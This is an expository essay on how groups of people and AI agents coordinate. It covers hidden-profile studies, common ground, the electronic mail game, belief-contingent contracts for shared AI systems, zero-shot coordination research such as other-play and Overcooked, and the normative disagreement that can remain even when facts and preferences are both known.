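In these studies, "preferences" means early opinions about which candidate is best, like the passenger's opinion about the coast road. All the members want to pick the best candidate, so the studies don't test what happens when people's interests conflict. If one member wanted a friend to get the job, it would help the others to know that before they heard her describe the candidates.

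Keeping opinions quiet would solve only part of the problem, because people would still be attached to their own. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve hidden profiles even if the members exchanged every relevant fact. Someone who already favours B tends to judge the facts in B's favour as more important and more accurate than those against it.

### Groups of AI agents

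Large language models have similar trouble with hidden profiles. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to a town beyond a tunnel, a city beyond a bridge, or a hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so it looks like a poor choice. But one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the hill, which also has a driveway.

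Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start were correct 60.4% of the time. On the same tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for those that had all the facts from the start.

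The agents' main problem was that they didn't share enough of what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion, but 92.6% of the time when every agent had to disclose all its information in its first message. Merely asking agents to share everything helped much less, raising accuracy to 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks. Weaker groups often agreed on an option before the important facts had come up.

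Li and colleagues also tried a procedure that delays the decision. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the evidence and vote. On the 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80%, and two Gemini models improved almost as much. The result fits the advice to put facts before opinions but doesn't test it directly, because the procedure also requires agents to share facts and criticise the leading option, which ordinary discussion doesn't. The main experiments didn't compare groups that announced their opinions first with groups that withheld them.

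Criticism alone has mixed effects. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree with the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change cut the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Newer models still have the problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents solved 43.1% of the same 65 tasks when they simply took turns speaking, and all of them when a program managed the discussion. Across 12 models, the average share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 83%.

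The program uses the agents' opinions to decide what to ask for next and whom to ask. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program may then ask an agent who disagrees with the rest to explain why, or ask an agent who has said little for new facts. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time, accuracy fell most without requests to quiet agents, while removing requests to explain a disagreement made the least difference. The comparison with turn-taking somewhat favors the program, since the program can try out several next messages and keep the best one. But the result shows that opinions needn't hinder the sharing of facts if someone uses them to work out which facts are missing.

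## Which facts must be shared, and can parties who disagree about them cooperate?

Two parties need common ground before they can settle anything by talking. For example, the message "Usual place at eight" would be nearly useless to a stranger, but a friend already knows which café the sender means and that eight is in the evening, and the sender counts on that.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined common ground in terms of what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what they believe. Suppose Ann points out a woman across the room to Ben as "your manager", but Ben knows that the woman resigned this morning. He can let the mistake pass and still know whom Ann means. They need to share the assumption only while they are using it.

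The parties also have to check that they share the relevant facts, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. One person communicates something, the other shows that they have understood, and both move on once they understand each other well enough for their purpose. If Ann suggests meeting at the bridge, Ben may ask whether she means the footbridge, and her "yes" makes that part of their common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from the 1960s in which people described unfamiliar designs to each other over the telephone. Each pair developed its own names for the designs, and then needed fewer words and corrections.

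Language models do less of this checking than people do. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classifies how people and models build common ground in conversation, such as by clarifying a request or following up on an answer. In logged conversations, models asked for clarification about a third as often as people and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), models tend to carry on as if common ground already existed. More questions would not solve everything, because a clarifying question may make users feel understood even if the answer that follows is wrong.

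An assistant can also know a user's preferences well and still lack common ground with that user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether common ground survives when a personal agent compresses old conversations into memory and acts on it later. For example, an agent might remember that a user likes morning flights but forget that she never agreed to the one on Friday, and book it without her approval.

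### Knowing that the other person knows

Two people can each know a fact, and know that the other knows it, and still be unable to act on it together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example. The simplified version below uses invented numbers.

Ann and Ben run market stalls. One day in five, a cruise ship docks. If they both set up at the harbour that day, each earns £10 more than at their usual pitch. Anyone who goes to the harbour alone, or when there is no ship, loses £20. Only Ann can see whether a ship is in. If one is, her phone automatically emails Ben. His phone confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing. Ann and Ben then each look at how many messages their own phone has sent and decide where to go.

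1. Suppose Ben's phone has received nothing. It is 99.75% likely that there is no ship, so he stays at his usual pitch.
2. Suppose Ann's phone has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message failed or Ben's reply did. It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that her message failed, because his phone could reply only if her message arrived. If it failed, Ben is staying away. Even if he would come otherwise, going to the harbour would cost her about £5 on average, so she stays away too.
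3. Suppose Ben's phone has received one message and sent a reply, but has heard nothing more. It is again slightly more likely that his reply failed than that Ann's next message did. If his reply failed, Ann is staying away, as in step 2. So Ben stays away.
4. The same reasoning applies to Ann after two messages, then to Ben, and so on, however many messages they have exchanged.

On an average ship day, Ann and Ben's phones send about 100 messages. Both then know about the ship, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still never go to the harbour, because the ship never becomes common knowledge.

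Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and few people would reason through so many steps. The result also depends on the stakes. If going together earned each of them £30 instead of £10, Ann could sensibly go even after one unanswered message, as long as Ben went whenever he received a message. *Faulty Communication* shows that the problem can persist with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

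The automatic confirmations cause much of the problem. Suppose Ann's phone sent only one message and Ben's never replied. Ann would know that Ben had a 99% chance of receiving the message, so if he goes whenever he receives it, she can expect 0.99 × £10 − 0.01 × £20 = £9.70 from going. She wouldn't be expecting a reply, so not getting one wouldn't worry her. They could still both stay away because they distrusted each other, but they wouldn't have to.

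Telling both sides in the same way also helps. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, who can then coordinate if messages rarely fail. If a harbour master emailed Ann and Ben separately, each could be 99% sure that the other had the message, and would again expect £9.70 from going. With these stakes, they could still coordinate even if almost a third of the messages failed. Common knowledge is a safe basis for risky coordination, but a high enough chance that the other person knows can be sufficient.

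People take more risks when they have common knowledge. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, had participants decide whether to attempt something that would benefit them only if a partner attempted it too. Some participants learned the payoffs privately, some from a messenger who told both partners, and the rest over a loudspeaker. More people attempted to coordinate after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition. The research involved four experiments and 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

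People learned the same payoffs from the messenger as from the loudspeaker, but the loudspeaker announcement also gave them evidence about what their partner would expect them to do. They needed that evidence because a partner who doubted they would come might not turn up.

*Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports a similar effect in groups. In two studies with 4,111 people, each group had to contribute a minimum total before its members benefited. People were more likely to contribute when the minimum was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. The proposed explanation is that common knowledge reduces uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

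### When nobody knows the crucial fact

Sometimes nobody knows the fact, so nobody can announce it. Suppose ten villages are building a flood wall together. Each load of earth costs the village that brings it £1,000, and if the wall is too low, the flood will cost each village £20,000.

If everyone knows that the wall needs 100 loads, each village can bring ten. A village that held back one load would save £1,000 but cause a flood that cost it £20,000, so no village wants to hold back if the others bring their share. Now suppose nobody knows how bad the flood would be, but everyone expects damage of between £10,000 and £30,000 per village, with an average of £20,000. Holding back one load would still cost a village far more than it saved.

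Suppose instead that the villages know how much damage a flood would do but not how much earth they need. Any total from 50 to 150 loads is equally likely to be enough. One more load then lowers the risk of a flood by only one percentage point, which is worth £200 to the village that brings it but costs that village £1,000. The villages are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better to bring no earth, whatever the others do. If none of them brings any, each loses £20,000 in the flood, but bringing 15 loads each would have kept them all safe for £15,000 each.

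Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea in an experiment about dangerous climate change. When groups knew the threshold for catastrophe, the vast majority contributed enough to avoid it. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. Members of groups that were uncertain about the threshold also pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

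These players knew one another's preferences, since they all wanted to avoid a catastrophe at the lowest cost to themselves. They also had the same information about the threshold, but they failed because it was too vague to make any one contribution decisive. In July 1914 and before the Russo-Japanese war, by contrast, one side had some of the missing information and a motive to hide it.

But the facts don't have to be exact. If the villages could narrow the possible totals to a range of fewer than 20 loads, each load would lower the risk by more than five percentage points. That is worth more than £1,000 to the village that brings it, so holding back would no longer pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line in the level of uncertainty. Theory predicted that groups would succeed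 just below the line and fail just above it, and the results strongly supported this. Better measurement can therefore make a large difference when uncertainty is near the line, but hardly any otherwise.

### Making use of a disagreement

Parties who disagree about a fact can sometimes agree on a contract that depends on it. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain on Saturday, and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. They have to divide a prize worth 1 to each of them. An even split gives each 0.5. If Ann gets the whole prize when it rains and Ben gets it when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 by their own forecast. If they had both been 90% sure of rain, Ben would have expected only 0.1 from this contract and refused it.

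*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies this to a machine that acts for two parties, such as a robot that a couple buy together or an AI system that two countries share. Critch builds on Harsanyi's theorem that, when parties have the same beliefs, an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs. He shows that fixed weights can be inefficient when the parties' beliefs differ.

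A follow-up, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), also uses his example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. In the follow-up's version, Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

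A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal weight once it sees the cake would never do this. It would cut the cake in half, because 20 for each of them adds up to more than 30 for one and nothing for the other. No other fixed weights let both of them expect 27 either. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, for example, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

The solution is to change the weights according to who was right. Critch's argument starts from what each party expects before the machine is switched on. An efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of those two expectations. Each party's expectation is an average over everything the machine might observe, and each uses their own probabilities to work it out. So when the machine actually observes something, it should choose the action that maximises

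*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed, and *E* is the payoff that party would now expect from the action. The machine calculates *E* using that party's own beliefs.

Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so she gets it all. If each had been only 60% sure, splitting the cake would have scored 10 and giving it all to Alice 9. In this example, the bet is worthwhile only if both are more than two-thirds sure of their guess, because the second half of the cake is worth less to each of them than the first.

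Over many observations, the weights can change greatly. If Alice gave a 60% chance to what happened on each of ten days, and Bob gave it 40%, her weight would end up about 58 times his. Bob accepted the arrangement because he expected his own weight to grow instead. Critch and Russell note that such contracts are useful only if both parties remain willing to uphold them after one has lost.

These bets still require some shared facts. Alice and Bob can disagree about the colour of the cake, but they have to agree on which actions are open to the robot and what it might observe. In Critch's original version, they even disagree about how the robot's sensors will see the cake. The contract still works because it depends on the sensor reading, which they both accept as the test. Similarly, two farmers without a rain gauge would have to agree on how to measure rainfall before they could bet on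 it.

The model also assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and the policy they have chosen. The machine has to know what each party wants as well, and Critch lists learning this and getting the parties to report it honestly among the unsolved problems. A machine that served Alice and ignored Bob would still count as efficient.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Two people can both expect to gain from a deal that is bound to leave one of them worse off. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either could back down, but both go ahead because each expects to win, even though one of them will die.

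Suppose that each man values winning at 10, dying at −50 and staying at home at 0, and is 90% sure that he will win. Each then expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But their true chances of winning must add up to 100%, so at least one of them has a chance of 50% or less. The duel is worth −20 or less to him, and he would stay at home if he knew his true odds.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice but have conflicting reasons for it. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes that. The other group values the old way of life and thinks the country is too small to attract much business,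 so it expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin argues that the international organisation paying for the bridge shouldn't treat the public's agreement as a reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons conflict. He doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse.

Such cases aren't rare in theory. Mongin shows that if two people have different beliefs and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons. The bet on the cake is one such choice. Alice and Bob both want the robot to follow it, Alice because she expects a red cake and Bob because he expects a green one.

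Several economists have therefore proposed stricter tests of mutual gain. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would have society follow a unanimous preference only if everyone agrees on the probabilities relevant to the choice. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, allow the parties to disagree, but require that some single set of probabilities would make the deal good for all of them. They reason that tastes can't be mistaken, but if two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be wrong.

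The cake bet fails this second test. Whatever odds Alice and Bob shared, their expected payoffs from the bet would add up to 30, so at least one of them would expect 15 or less, when an even split would have given that person 20. Ann and Ben's bet on the weather also fails, but it does less damage. Each expects to gain at the other's expense, but the prize is worth 1 in total however they divide it.

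Some contracts that depend on a disputed fact could suit both parties even without the dispute. Suppose an umbrella seller earns £200 on wet days and £100 on dry ones, while an ice-cream seller earns the reverse. They agree that whoever has the better day will pay the other £50, so each earns £150 whatever the weather. If the umbrella seller is 60% sure of a dry day and the ice-cream seller is 60% sure of a wet one, each expects only £140 without the deal. If they dislike risk, the deal would also suit them both if they agreed that the odds were 50%. Part of the gain is real because the deal replaces an uncertain income with a steady one.

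### What the bet replaces

Whether a bet is a real gain also depends on what the parties would do without it. Critch and Russell are more concerned with persuading countries to share a powerful AI system than with making two people happy about a cake. Countries that can't agree on how a shared system should behave may race to build separate ones, leaving each less time to make its own safe.

Suppose Alice and Bob can't agree to split the cake, and each would end up with a payoff of 5 if they had no robot in common. The possibilities then look like this:

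| | What each expects by their own odds | Average for the two at any shared odds |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared robot** | 5 | 5 |
| **Robot splits the cake** | 20 | 20 |
| **Robot settles the bet** | 27 | 15 |

Compared with an even split, the bet gains Alice and Bob nothing at any shared odds. Compared with having no shared robot, it passes the no-betting test, because at shared odds of 50% each would expect 15 instead of 5. So if two parties would cooperate only with the bet, they can gain from cooperating even though the bet itself adds nothing. If they would have cooperated anyway, the bet may only make the result worse. The argument for such contracts therefore depends on a claim about how people negotiate, which Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't establish.

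Mongin's objection is also about whether a third party, such as the organisation that pays for the bridge, should endorse what others agree on, so it doesn't show that the parties shouldn't be free to make the deal themselves. He also applies the objection to people who agree on all the facts. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first result enough to put up with the second, and the other does the reverse. Mongin thinks a third party still has no reason to endorse their choice. This is less convincing as an objection to mutual gain, since both groups know what they will get and prefer it to having no bridge, as in many ordinary compromises.

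A third party that wants to form its own view can't easily avoid the problem. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who has one consistent set of probabilities and values and follows every unanimous preference. If the people's beliefs and values differ enough, the observer must copy one person's beliefs or values, or no such observer can exist. Critch's machine avoids this by judging Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's, without ever settling on one view of the facts. For people who can't put exact probabilities on events, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar impossibility results to spurious unanimity, and Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test itself may be too narrow.

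### Comparing evidence first

People who agree about the odds can still all be wrong. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Ann and Ben each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that they drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even.

Suppose Ann and Ben both draw white, so the total is two. Ann thinks it is 90% likely that Ben drew black, which would make the total one, so she puts the chance of an even total at 10%. Ben reasons the same way. They would both turn down a joint investment that pays off only if the total is even, although it is certain to pay. An observer who heard both estimates could work out that the total is two, because only someone who had drawn a white ball would give such a low estimate.

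Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that society should follow people's unanimous preferences whenever their beliefs match. This rule would endorse Ann and Ben's refusal. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the rule can require society to go against what everyone would prefer if they had pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would also know enough to pool the information for them.

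Ann and Ben could correct the mistake by telling each other their estimates, without saying which balls they had drawn. Ann would realise from Ben's 10% that he had drawn white too, and both would change their estimate to 100%. Groups with a hidden profile have a harder task, because an opinion about which candidate is best reveals much less about the facts behind it.

As Mongin notes, Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge. In Critch's model, Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs but still disagree, and neither wants to change their mind. If they are fully rational, they must have started with different probabilities.

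In practice, many people who are ready to bet haven't reached that stage. If Bob saw the baker buy green colouring, Alice would do better to find out why he is so sure than to bet. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in the machine's decisions in return for what Bob knows, but he leaves open how to arrange the trade.

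## If facts and preferences are both known, what can still go wrong?

Two hunters can go after a stag together or hunt hares separately. It takes both of them to bring down a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt. Its payoffs might look like this:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

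If Column hunts stag, Row does best to hunt stag too, so neither hunter has a reason to cheat, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Column hunts hare, Row does best to hunt hare, so there are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Row should hunt stag only if there is at least a 75% chance that Column will too, because 0.75 × 4 = 3, the payoff from hunting hare. Both hunters know the whole table, including that the other would rather share a stag. Row may still hunt hare because Row doubts that Column will take the risk, and Column may have the same doubt about Row.

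Parties can also fail to cooperate when several ways of coordinating are equally good. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, cite a video of two self-driving Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go through. That caution works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead, but two equally cautious cars can block each other. Either car could go first, and neither the road nor the cars' goals determine which one should.

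People often solve such problems by using something outside the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. Any place would do if both chose it, and many people chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called this a focal point, an option that stands out to both people and that each expects the other to notice. Focal points depend on a shared background, so two visitors who had never heard of the station would need a different one, even if they had a complete map of the city and knew exactly how much each wanted to meet.

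### The odd lever

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what strangers should do without any such background. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. The nine look alike, so strangers who choose among them match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both pull the tenth, they score 0.9.

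Self-play, a common way of training AI agents, would never lead them to this choice. An agent practises with a copy of itself, and the pair can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different lever, so agents from different pairs will usually score nothing together.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains agents for zero-shot coordination, which means working successfully with a partner they have never practiced with. During training, it randomly relabels whatever the rules treat alike. An agent that always pulls "lever three" then fails to match its partner, whose lever three is a different lever. Only the odd lever, which the rules treat differently from the rest, works reliably.

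They also tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. Out of a possible 25 points, self-play agents averaged about 24 with the partner they had trained with but only 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second. Relabelling the colours raised the average with unfamiliar partners to 15.3. Adding extra training in judging which cards were playable raised it to 22.1, compared with 17.7 for that training alone.

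Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of these agents. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent, so learning to avoid arbitrary codes seems to help agents cooperate with people too.

Other-play needs a list of what is interchangeable in a game, such as the colours in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that this list is hard to compute. They got competitive results without one by training agents at successive levels, each learning to play well with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time.

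### Cooking with a stranger

From 2019, many researchers tested AI agents with human partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen. Both cooks can see everything and gain from each delivery, but they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together. When paired with a computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker in tests with real people.

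Later agents did better. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat an expert human partner's average score.

When players fail in the game, it isn't always clear whether they lack a shared convention or don't know each other's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The AI partner keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless. The AI needed to notice what the cook wanted, and a better way of dividing the kitchen would not have helped.

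Researchers still used Overcooked in 2026, often in harder versions. *NestRL* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark but uses a kitchen with several recipes, so the players have to settle on one. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests teams of two and three in kitchens where good solo work isn't enough for a high score. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that training with varied partners and kitchens beats earlier methods across the five original kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), teams of a person and an AI agent generally scored lower than teams of AI agents. The paper attributes the difference to the participants' experience with the game, so skill may be part of the explanation.

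### What does the light mean?

To separate coordination from skills such as planning a route, Hayler and colleagues gave LLM agents much simpler games. In one, Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal to Bob for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also give up 5 to remove the wall.

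If Alice and Bob had agreed that "on" means cat, they would earn 10 every time. But strangers have no such agreement, and "on" could just as well mean dog. If Bob guesses from the light, they average 0. Removing the wall gives them 10 − 5 = 5 for certain.

The agents had all the rules and payoffs and were instructed to aim for high scores with other agents. Pairs of different models still scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro observed that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then turned on the light to mean "cat". Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

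More capable models weren't reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its low reasoning setting, but did so 74% of the time at its high one. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6% of the time at low and 11% at high. Models did worse when told they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%, as if both copies would always read the light the same way, though they might not.

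Words can provide more than one focal point, and players may then choose different ones. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, and a different one was marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if both models' programs had followed it.

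Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid actions that rely on an arbitrary convention. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with itself, had averaged 4.5 and −0.75 in the game with the wall. With the instruction, both scored 5 every time. But in a ten-round version, where a pair can work out a code in the early rounds and use it later, the same instruction lowered their averages from 83 and 96 to 50. They kept giving up points to reveal the answer. Such caution therefore suits strangers who meet only once, but can stop partners from developing a convention when they meet repeatedly.

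### Joining a group that already cooperates

A newcomer often joins people who already work well together. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask whether an AI system can fit in if it knows only that about them. In their model, two players repeat a game for a fixed number of rounds. Each knows its own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not its partner's. The members of the group meet two conditions:

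- **They are individually rational.** Whatever its partner does, a member earns nearly as much over the whole game as it would have earned from the best single action.
- **They succeed with one another.** Two members almost always do about as well as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

The second condition doesn't guarantee a good result in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows the members to defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

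Loftin and colleagues show that these conditions are not enough for a newcomer who has never watched the group. Their proof uses a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which members tell each other their types. They then play whatever pattern the group has adopted for that pair of types. If a partner gets the opening wrong, the member abandons the pattern and pursues only its own payoffs.

Suppose each player has *N* actions and the handshake lasts *k* rounds. If the newcomer has seen *M* different openings, counting both players' moves, and all openings are equally likely, it fails the handshake with probability

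(1 − 1/*N*^*k*) × (1 − *M*/*N*^(2*k*))

With two actions and three rounds, one player has 8 possible sequences and the pair has 64. A newcomer that has seen none of them fails the handshake 87.5% of the time, and one that has seen 48 of the 64 still fails 22% of the time. With four actions and five rounds, the pair has more than a million possible sequences. In the worst case, the partner loses its whole payoff in every round after a failed handshake.

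The theorem shows only that such a group can exist. A real team would probably forgive a clumsy greeting. But telling the newcomer everyone's preferences would not remove the problem. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek assume that both players know all the payoffs. Even then, a group can begin every game with a "secret code" and stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't know it.

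### Imitate, then commit

The newcomer can learn the handshake from records of members playing with each other. It could try to copy the members throughout the game, but it would need to know how they respond to every possible history. If each player has two actions, there are 1,024 possible histories after 5 rounds and about 10^60 after 100.

Loftin and colleagues propose a method that needs far fewer observations:

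1. The newcomer studies how members with its own preferences play the first few rounds.
2. It copies them in those rounds with its new partner. If the copying is good and members usually reach a good pattern this quickly, the pair will too.
3. It looks at how often each combination of actions occurred and commits to a fixed way of playing from then on. It chooses this so that the partner can expect to do at least as well as before by adapting to it.
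4. The partner is individually rational, so it adapts, or does something else that pays it about as much.

Dora, the delivery driver, gets 5 when she goes and the other driver waits, and 3 when she waits and he goes. Suppose the other driver is now a newcomer, and they took turns during the opening, so Dora averaged 4. The newcomer can toss a coin once to decide whether to always wait or always go. Dora learns to go if he always waits, which gets her 5, and to wait if he always goes, which gets her 3. Her expected payoff before the toss is still 4, and he didn't have to find out how much she values going first.

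If members were rational but didn't succeed with one another, even unlimited records might contain only bad patterns. If they succeeded with one another but weren't otherwise rational, they could punish one wrong move for the rest of the game, so the newcomer would have to copy them perfectly to the end.

The method needs far fewer recorded games than full imitation, but its guarantee still requires many. With two actions, four types and a five-round opening, it takes about 150 million games, by the formula, to ensure that copying errors add no more than 0.05 to the partner's average loss. This is an upper limit, and a newcomer might need far fewer in practice. The records must also include the players' types, so the newcomer needs to know the preferences of the people it learned from, even though it doesn't need to know its partner's in advance.

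*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* applies the same model to AI assistants, where a type represents how someone likes to work with others. In its hypothetical example, Alice, a team leader, spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate. It still sends curt messages under pressure and gives work to colleagues who have said they can't take it on. The colleagues stop telling the assistant about their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask, and Alice eventually stops using it.

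An assistant trained to imitate conversations between people may have seen few cases in which colleagues withhold information because they no longer trust the assistant. The paper therefore argues that imitation may be the wrong goal for training, and that assistants should learn to keep a partnership going. It supports this with theorems about repeated games and doesn't test it on assistants. Applying the theorems to assistants is a large step, because the method relies on the partner adapting to the AI system's fixed behaviour, and a partner may adapt by leaving, as Alice did.

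### Promises that bind

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this if there is no penalty for breaking it.

A conditional commitment can solve the problem. Suppose the players can sign a contract that fines anyone who defects 0.6, but takes effect only if both sign. With the payoffs given at the start, defecting on a cooperator then earns 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. Defecting on a defector gives −0.6, which is worse than the −0.5 from cooperating. So if both sign, both cooperate. Signing is also safe, because if the other player refuses, the contract doesn't take effect and both get 0 as before.

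A contract that fines defectors needs someone who can see who defected and collect the fine. States often have nobody to do this, which is why Fearon treated the risk of broken agreements as a cause of war separate from hidden information.

If two computer programs can read each other's code, each could cooperate when the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of such a program would cooperate, and neither owner could gain by secretly changing a line. But two programs that differed only in wording would defect against each other, so their owners would first have to agree on which version to use.

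### Which division is fair?

Being able to commit doesn't help if the parties commit to different deals. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues study this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using a game in which two people, Row and Column, want to go to a concert together. If both go to Bach, Row gets a payoff of 4 and Column gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, they get nothing. They could also toss a coin to decide where to go.

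| | Row, Column | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Coin toss** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the highest total will choose Bach, while someone who cares most about the worse-off person will choose Stravinsky. The coin toss gives the highest product of the two payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. All three standards are impartial, since none of them depends on who is Row and who is Column. They disagree because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, a coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard.

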